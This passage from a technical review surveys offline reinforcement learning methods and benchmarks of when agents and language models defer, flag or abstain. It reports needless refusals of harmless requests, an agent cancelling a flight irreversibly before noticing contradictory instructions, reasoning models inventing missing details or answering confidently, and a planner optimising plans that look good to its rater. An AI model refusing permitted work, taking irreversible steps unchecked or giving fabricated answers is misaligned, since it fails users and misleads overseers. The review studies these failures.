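where R is the largest possible reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, total rewards lie between −100 and 100. The shortfall is then at most 1.3 if the best policy stays in known territory for 500 steps. If it leaves after 10, the limit is 181, which guarantees almost nothing. MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 benchmark tasks. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the released code has no HALT state, so those scores may not test the method as described.

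Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used a gradual penalty, so that an agent can take a few doubtful steps if they lead somewhere good. It practises with the reward

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is meant to be at least as large as the error in the predicted outcome. If it always is, and λ is large enough, the total penalised reward is never more than the policy would really earn.

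In MOPO's practical version, each network predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, and the penalty u is the largest spread that any network predicts, so it doesn't measure disagreement between networks. Suppose one network predicts a blood level of 30 and another predicts 90, each with a spread of 1. The penalty is 1, even though they disagree by 60. If both predict 60 with a spread of 20, the penalty is 20, even though they agree. Later descriptions often don't make this distinction clear. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that MOPO-style methods typically estimate uncertainty from ensemble disagreement, but *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original MOPO paper tried only the spread and that others added ensemble-based measures later.

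Yu and colleagues also ran two tests in which the agent had to depart from the recorded behaviour to succeed. In one, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, and the agent had to make it jump. In the other, they showed a four-legged robot walking straight ahead, and the agent had to make it walk at a 30-degree angle. The table shows the average total reward. The third row gives the better of two BRAC methods, which penalise departures from the behaviour policy.

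| | Jumping | Walking at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Best recorded run | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Best BRAC method | 1,070 | 2,333 |
| Same imagined practice without a penalty | 2,971 | 14 |

These results are good evidence that an agent can gain by departing from the recorded data, and that some kind of penalty can make this much more reliable. They don't show that disagreement identifies which departures are safe, because MOPO didn't measure disagreement.

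Two further methods do use disagreement, but about values instead of outcomes. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained N value networks and moved all of them towards

r + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_N),

with each Q evaluated at the next state and action. They call this SAC-N. (The full formula also rewards some randomness in the policy.) If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of them is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for two networks, 1.5 for ten and 3 for 500. Where the networks agree, the penalty almost vanishes, however unusual the action.

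An and colleagues justify penalizing disagreement among the networks with an argument close to the one for ambiguity-based deferral. They argue that an agent shouldn't have to avoid an unfamiliar action if it can predict the action's value with confidence. Their agents did choose a wider range of actions than agents trained with CQL, a leading method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the record. But the networks also disagreed much more about random actions than about recorded ones, so the penalty acts partly as a familiarity test.

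SAC-N needed up to 500 networks on some tasks, because the outputs of networks trained on the same record tend to slope the same way near the recorded actions, so the networks agree about some untried ones. EDAC, an improved version, trains the networks to have different slopes and needed fewer than 50. An and colleagues tested both on D4RL, a standard collection of records, mostly from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100. Over 18 tasks, SAC-N averaged 84.5 and EDAC 85.2, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 49.9 for imitation. On a small record of people using a robotic hand to turn a pen, SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC 52.1.

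### Pessimism over a version space

Ensembles stand in for a version space, and theorists have studied what an agent could achieve with the real thing. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, consider all the models of the world that fit the record. For each policy, the agent finds the model in which that policy does worst, and then it picks the policy whose worst case is best:

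choose π to maximise min J(π, m) over all m in the version space,

where J(π, m) is the total reward that policy π earns in model m.

In the dose example with slightly curved relationships, suppose the reward is minus the outcome's distance from the target of 30. Doses 2 and 4 are certain to score −10. At worst, dose 3 scores −0.02 and dose 40 scores about −904, so the agent gives dose 3.

The reasoning behind the guarantee is short:

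1. If the true model is in the version space, the chosen policy really earns at least its worst case.
2. That worst case is at least as good as the worst case of any other policy, because the agent chose the best one.

The agent's reward therefore falls short of a rival policy's by at most the difference between the rival's true reward and its worst-case reward. This difference is small if the record contains enough information to estimate the rival's reward accurately. The record doesn't have to cover what every policy would do, hence the term *partial coverage*. But if the best policy relies on something the record doesn't determine, the agent isn't guaranteed to match it.

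Pessimism differs from deferral in that a pessimistic agent may act even when its models disagree about an action's value. Suppose the models value one action at 50 or 90 and agree that every other action is worth 40. A pessimistic agent takes the disputed action, because even the lower estimate of 50 is better than 40. An agent that could consult an expert might ask instead, but pessimism does not require it to.

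Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same principle to value functions. For each policy, they keep all the value functions that fit the recorded data and use the lowest value any of them gives for the starting state. They argue that this avoids some of the excess caution of penalties applied at every step. For example, suppose a plan earns 10 on the first day and nothing on the second under one hypothesis, and nothing on the first day and 10 on the second under another. Taking the worst case for each day gives a total of 0, although the plan earns 10 in total under either hypothesis.

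Their guarantee requires the designer to know how well the set of value functions can fit, in order to decide which ones to keep. Realizability, which means that the set contains the true value function, isn't always enough. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the set must also be *complete* for the rival policy, meaning that applying the update r + γQ to any value function in the set must on average give another function in the set. For other policies, realizability is enough.

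Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that this worst-case formula covers both BCQ and MOPO, which differ in the set of models they guard against and in how strictly they do so. BCQ's support constraint guards against models in which an unrecorded action could have almost any outcome. MOPO's ensemble penalty guards against fewer possibilities, so it allows more actions but relies more on its networks.

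### Networks that learn from one another

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that using the lowest of several estimates can make an agent less cautious rather than more. In SAC-N and EDAC, all the networks learn from the same low target. Lowering an estimate in one place can raise it in another, just as lowering the leftmost point on a graph tilts the fitted line and raises its right-hand end. Over many updates, penalizing some actions can therefore raise the estimated value of others.

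Ghasemipour and colleagues worked out the effect for simple linear value functions and randomly generated records, using the average of the estimates minus their standard deviation as the shared target. In 221 of 1,000 simulations, the penalty, which was meant to lower estimates, raised the estimate for at least one state-action pair.

In the MSG method, each network learns only from its own estimates. The agent then uses the average of these estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation. One test used mazes in which a four-legged robot has to find its way to a far corner, with training data from the robot running along arbitrary paths. With 64 networks, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two tasks in the largest maze, where the best earlier method had scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions in which the networks shared training targets failed completely, though their code differed by only two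 lines. On 7 of 12 simpler D4RL tasks, using the lowest of 64 estimates as a shared target did much worse than using the lowest of four. So SAC-N's success with hundreds of networks doesn't mean that adding networks always helps.

Networks trained independently can still make the same mistakes, and MSG has trouble with narrow records. If a record shows only an expert's good actions, the networks have no examples showing that other actions are bad. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore add a term, similar to CQL's, that favours recorded actions. With 64 networks, the best settings included this term in five of the six maze tasks, so MSG usually worked best when it combined the two rules. Giving the term too much weight hurt performance more than leaving it out.

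### Failure with a perfect model

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that perfect predictions can make an agent perform much worse. If ensemble penalties worked by protecting the agent from wrong predictions, better predictions should have improved its results. The experiment replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which removed the penalties because there was no error to penalise. The score of MOBILE, a leading method, fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on a task with a hopping robot and from 87.7 to 7.2 on one with a walking robot, but hardly changed on one with a running robot, going from 74.6 to 72.2. Every other method that penalises model errors becomes identical to MOBILE when the model is perfect, so all of them would fail in the same way.

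The cause is the length of the imagined practice runs, which designers keep short because small errors in a model's predictions build up. Suppose each run starts from a recorded state at position 0 and lasts five steps, and the agent can move at most one unit per step. It can reach position 5 only at the end of a run. The value of position 4 depends on the value of position 5, but no run continues from position 5, so nothing corrects its estimated value. If that estimate is 1,000, the agent learns to head for position 5 whatever the real rewards are.

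Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. In a simple test environment, giving the agent the correct values for 0.4% of states prevented the failure.

They conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. A learned model tends to be less certain far from the recorded data, which is also where edge-of-reach states lie, so penalizing uncertain predictions kept agents away from those states. This weakens the usual interpretation of the benchmark scores. It also shows that it matters what the hypotheses agree about. Here, there was no uncertainty about what each action would do, yet the values the agent used to choose between actions were almost arbitrary.

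Their remedy, RAVL, drops the penalty on predictions and uses the lowest of several value estimates, as EDAC does. With the true simulator, it scored 107.2 on the hopping task and 101.2 on the walking task. Using the lowest estimate allows more novelty in RAVL than in EDAC. EDAC's networks are trained only on recorded actions, so they tend to disagree about any action that differs from those. RAVL's networks are also trained on new actions that the agent tries in the model, so they mainly disagree about edge-of-reach states. In the dose example, RAVL could learn the value of dose 3 by trying it in the model, if the model predicted its effects well. Sims and colleagues say that D4RL's learned models are unusually accurate, and that elsewhere an agent may also need a penalty on predictions.

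### Which approach suits which record

The table shows Sims and colleagues' average D4RL scores for three simulated robots, obtained with learned models. The "medium" records come from a half-trained agent, and the "mixed" records come from an agent as it learned. The last column is for records that combine medium and expert behaviour.

| Method | Random | Medium | Mixed | Medium and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
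| Imitation | 2.4 | 56.1 | 24.8 | 62.7 |
| CQL | 14.0 | 62.8 | 69.5 | 100.3 |
| EDAC | 23.4 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 110.6 |
| MOPO | 25.9 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 |
| RAVL | 27.6 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 109.2 |

Methods that practise in a model did best on random and mixed records, which contain varied actions but few good ones. EDAC was slightly ahead on the other two types. With purely expert records, a learner gains little by departing from the recorded actions. In An and colleagues' results for the same robots, imitation averaged 102.7 on such records and EDAC averaged 110.7.

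Newer work mostly fits this pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its uncertainty-based method beat BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC, and attributes their weaker results to being tied to a behaviour policy that may be poor. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO, which is also uncertainty-based, often fails to reach expert performance even when the recorded data contains it. Support constraints have also improved. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added several later design choices to TD3+BC and got a much stronger method, so some of the older performance gaps may reflect implementation more than the choice of rule.

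Ni and colleagues question whether an agent should be pessimistic at all. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two slot machines but has recorded data only for the first, which pays out half the time. If the penalty for disagreement among its models is large enough, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out 90% of the time. Their agent instead maximises its average reward over the models in an ensemble, so it tries the second machine briefly and then keeps playing whichever is better.

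The full method, NEUBAY, matched leading pessimistic methods overall on 33 datasets and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality datasets and on medium-quality ones with moderate coverage. It still uses disagreement, but only to decide when to end an imagined run, and its runs often last 64 to 512 steps. The approach depends on being able to try actions after training, which is reasonable for a slot machine but not for a drug dose that might kill the patient.

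Comparisons between these methods are less reliable than they appear from the scores. MOPO scored 17.8 on the medium records for the walking robot in its own paper and 84.1 in Sims and colleagues' table. The difference may reflect changes to the benchmark and to MOPO's settings. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers often tune such settings with extensive, undocumented trials in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. To choose the best λ this way, a hospital would have to try the doses recommended under each setting on patients.

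## What refusing the unfamiliar costs a capable system

A dosing program that keeps to recorded doses can't give the dose of 3 that would have hit the target. Such losses grow as systems become more capable. Tallinn and Ngo write in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that AI systems are becoming more useful particularly because they generalise better beyond their training data. People want help with a bug in a program nobody else has written, or with travel plans after a strike that began this morning. A strict familiarity rule would make the system refuse these requests.

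The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses driving as an example in Arbital's *Scalable AI control*. A car that learns only to copy human drivers can never drive much better than they do. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to the brake lights ahead, so the car copies the delay even if it could brake at once. A familiarity rule would also hold back a car that had learned to brake sooner, because the recordings of human drivers contain no example of anyone braking that fast.

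Christiano calls a technique for controlling AI scalable if it keeps working as systems become more capable. Citing him, Taylor and colleagues warn that if safety techniques don't scale, "large gaps will emerge" between what people can achieve safely and what they can achieve efficiently. A wide gap also gives people a reason to switch the safeguard off. Taylor and colleagues therefore want ambiguity-detecting systems to query their users "only when necessary". Refusing unfamiliar inputs is much less of a drawback in routine work, such as reading ordinary scans from a familiar machine, because unfamiliar inputs seldom appear there.

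### Interruptions in a long task

Even a low refusal rate can prevent a system from working alone for long. If each step has a chance p of triggering a refusal, independently of the other steps, the chance of completing n steps without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that refuses 2% of steps finishes a 100-step task without interruption about 13% of the time. The table shows how this chance changes with refusal rate and task length.

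| Refusal rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |

Designers often set familiarity tests to refuse 5% of familiar inputs. At that rate, the test would almost always interrupt a 100-step task, even if every input were familiar. To let 90% of such tasks finish, designers would have to cut the rate to about 0.1%, and the test would then miss more of the inputs it should catch.

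The formula is too pessimistic if refusals come in clusters. For example, a redesigned website might make ten steps in a row look unfamiliar. If all refusals came in runs of ten, a 2% refusal rate would leave about 82% of 100-step tasks uninterrupted. A single approval might also cover a whole run.

Frequent questions also use up people's attention. Suppose one person supervises 50 agents that each take a step every minute. If 2% of steps trigger a question, the person gets one question a minute. If each question takes three minutes to understand, the job needs three people. If one step in 1,000 is dangerous and the test always catches it, 19 of every 20 questions are false alarms. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 95% of the time but would let every dangerous step through.

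Ambiguity-based deferral avoids these drawbacks only if the hypotheses agree about most new inputs. If they disagree about nearly all new inputs, the agent has to ask roughly as often as it would under a strict familiarity rule.

### Approval instead of refusal

Defenders of familiarity tests can reply that an agent doesn't have to give up every unfamiliar step, because it can flag the step for a person to check. Yudkowsky suggests this in Arbital's entry on conservative concepts, where he says the aim is to stop drastic steps from happening automatically, not to cripple the AI's abilities. For example, a system whose measure of side effects had a loophole might plan to turn all the matter within reach into pink-painted cars. If the plan included taking stars apart for material, the system would flag that step as unlike anything in previously approved plans, and a person would have a chance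 to stop it.

Flagging unusual steps before a plan starts can also reduce interruptions. If a 100-step plan has two unusual steps, a person can review both at once and then leave the agent to work. This doesn't help with surprises along the way, such as a website that has changed.

The larger difficulty is that people are often bad at judging unfamiliar steps. Christiano gives the example of a world-class party planner that learns from its user's ratings. If it is better than the user at planning, it has to produce plans that look good to the user instead of plans that are good. Reviewers who reject every step they don't understand lose most of the benefit of a capable system, but approving those steps gives up most of the protection. Flagging is therefore worthwhile when flags are rare and reviewers can tell good steps from bad ones. When flags are common, it mostly shifts the burden from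 the system to the reviewer.

### Agents that can hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for comparing rules for when an agent should hand over control. An agent that has mastered one set of tasks faces a changed set, such as larger mazes, harder game levels or blocks in new colours. At each step, the rule decides whether the agent or a simulated expert acts. The designer must choose the rule without access to the expert or the new tasks. The 19 environments are three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm.

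Each step of expert help lowers the agent's score by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step. If α is 0.5, each step of help deducts 0.1 points. An agent that leaves the whole task to the expert then scores 10 − 5 = 5 points, while an agent that reaches 10 points with only ten steps of help scores 9. The final score combines results for several values of α because users differ in how much they mind being asked for help.

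Danesh and colleagues compared three main kinds of rule:

- *Confidence rules* ask for help when the agent's scores for its possible actions show no clear favourite.
- *Deep SVDD*, a novelty detector, trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point, and asks for help when a new input lands far from it.
- *Random asking* requests help with a fixed probability at every step.

To tune these rules without the new tasks, they simulated the situation on the old ones, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert.

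No rule had the best score in more than three of the 19 environments. Confidence rules did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten of them, and the gaps were largest in the video games and robot tasks. Asking at random beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that simple confidence rules are often enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves rather than how its surroundings look.

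This is weak evidence against novelty-based abstention, because 10 of 19 is barely more than half and the benchmark includes only one novelty detector. It also isn't evidence for ambiguity-based deferral, because confidence rules don't measure disagreement among hypotheses.

To see how much better rules could be, Danesh and colleagues also trained some by trial and error on the new tasks, with the expert present, and got much better results in ten of the 19 environments. In 15 of the 19, these rules did better when they received direct observations of the environment than when they received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. That fits the earlier CoinRun experiments, in which the agent's features seemed to lack information about the coin. The simulated experts never get tired, and the penalty for asking them is always the same, so the benchmark can't measure how frequent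 questions affect a person's attention.

### Faults in a simulated lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared detection methods, including novelty detectors and ensemble disagreement. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, and then introduced nine kinds of fault. Some faults corrupted the recorded sensor readings, and others changed the engines or the physics during the flight. They tested each fault on 20 flights of up to 500 steps, with the fault starting at step 166.

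Two of the detectors use an ensemble of networks that predict the result of each action. *Disagreement* measures how much their predictions differ, while *prediction error* measures how far the closest prediction is from the actual result. *Reconstruction error* comes from a network that learns to compress and rebuild data from normal flights, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar input. *Recent patterns* are statistics such as averages and slopes over the last few steps.

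The table shows each detector's average over the nine faults. The AUROC compares steps from faulty flights with steps at the same times in normal flights. The false alarm rate is the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of faulty steps. This is not the same measure as FPR@95. The delay is the number of steps before the first alarm, capped at 334. It uses a separate threshold based on normal flights.

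| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Recent patterns | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |

The other two detectors were close to guessing.

The best detector depended on the fault. Recent patterns were best for noisy, missing and scrambled sensor readings, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for each. Density was best for a sudden shift in all the readings (0.997) and for a stuck engine (0.919). Prediction error was best for altered physics (0.927), gradual drift (0.869), delayed readings (0.697) and physics that changed only when the main engine fired (0.636). Neither ensemble disagreement nor reconstruction error was best for any fault.

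Disagreement among networks can miss a change in the physics. Suppose a car drives onto ice that its sensors can't detect. Its speed, position and steering are all familiar, so every network predicts that it will turn, but it slides straight on. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, similarly argue that uncertainty estimates miss changes in the effects of actions. They propose testing how likely each observed change of state would have been in training. Such a test can detect the slide only after it has begun, which is too late for the driver to ask for help before turning.

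The false alarm rates are far too high for an agent that has to work alone. If false alarms at the 38% rate were independent, fewer than 1% of ten-step stretches would pass without one. For the actual alarm, Mittag and colleagues set the prediction-error threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal data. This kept false alarms down, but the first alarm came an average of 272 steps after the fault began. They present these figures as a demonstration of the benchmark on one simple task, not as a general ranking. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent could still have landed safely without help.

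### Why a language model holds back

A language model may hold back because a request is unfamiliar, because it lacks necessary information or because helping would be harmful. These reasons need separate tests. For example, "How much prednisone should I give my dog, at 5 mg per kg?" is an ordinary question, but the answer depends on the dog's weight. A familiarity test would accept the question, while a system that deferred when its hypotheses disagreed would ask for the weight, because each possible weight gives a different dose.

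*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar question to explain why models need to abstain. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions leave out necessary details, some have a false premise, and others depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. Some of the incomplete questions are ordinary maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted.

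One category covers questions whose correct answers have changed since the model was trained. This is the closest the benchmark comes to novelty, but the question itself may look entirely familiar, such as "Who is the prime minister?" asked after an election.

The 20 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, were good at recognising questions with no known answer but often failed in the other categories. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Additional training in reasoning made models abstain 24% less often on average, even on maths and science questions. The reasoning models often made up missing details, or expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail to abstain even though they show internal signs that a problem can't be solved. Kirichenko and colleagues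 found that a prompt describing when not to answer made models abstain more often, with few extra needless abstentions.

Needless refusals on safety grounds have a different cause. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that a model may refuse because it resembles a violent request. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two benchmarks for this problem. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are harmless. The XSTest researchers found that reacting to individual words instead of the whole request was a main cause of needless refusals.

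These refusals are almost the opposite of novelty-based abstention: the model refuses a harmless request because it is too similar to examples it has seen. Comparing hypotheses could help. "Refuse requests that mention killing" and "refuse requests for help with violence" may fit the same training examples but disagree about the Python question, so labeling that question would show which rule is right. Current models seem to have improved on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and describes the classic benchmarks of needless refusal as "close to saturated".

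### Acting and abstaining in 2026

A model can score well on holding back when it should by refusing too often, and on completing tasks by refusing too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. In one pair, the user asks for a briefing based on an approved 2024 document. In the version where the agent should hold back, the file is dated 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

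An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The pairs are also hard for a familiarity test, because a measure of general resemblance would probably rate the two versions almost the same.

The 17 models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others. They handled both tasks correctly in an average of 45.7% of pairs. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. Gemini was better at acting (90.5% versus 76.5%), while Claude was better at holding back (79.0% versus 65.4%). Models did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when sources contradicted each other (28%).

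The agents were no better at holding back when an action would change something than when the user only wanted information. Several also cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, and asking a person for help is of little use after an irreversible step. Among the failures in tasks where the problem emerged partway through, 74% came after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it.

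Making a model larger or letting it reason more doesn't necessarily help it abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots. Three sizes of GPT 5.4 abstained at similar rates, and more reasoning made the model abstain less.

Newer models vary widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, all with an option to abstain. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions for four of the models, calculated from the published rates.

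| Model | Correct answer listed: right / wrong / abstained | Correct answer missing: wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 / 3 / 63 | 26 / 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 / 20 / 36 | 53 / 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 / 38 / 6 | 90 / 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52 / 48 / 0 | 98 / 2 |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct answer is on the list, even though a model that can't identify that answer is right to abstain. By their measure, Astra is by far the most overcautious of the four. But when it answered, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with 52% for Terra. Per 100 questions, it gave 18 fewer right answers than Terra and 45 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than an abstention.

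The models responded much less to whether a correct answer was available. Removing it should have raised abstention to 100%, but abstention rose by only about five percentage points on average and 11 at most. Language models wrote and checked the questions without review by Arctic experts, so faulty questions may explain some of the errors. Even so, Astra's wrong answers rose from 3 to 26 per 100 questions when the correct answer was missing. A user who had learned to trust Astra when the list included the correct answer would have had no warning of the change.
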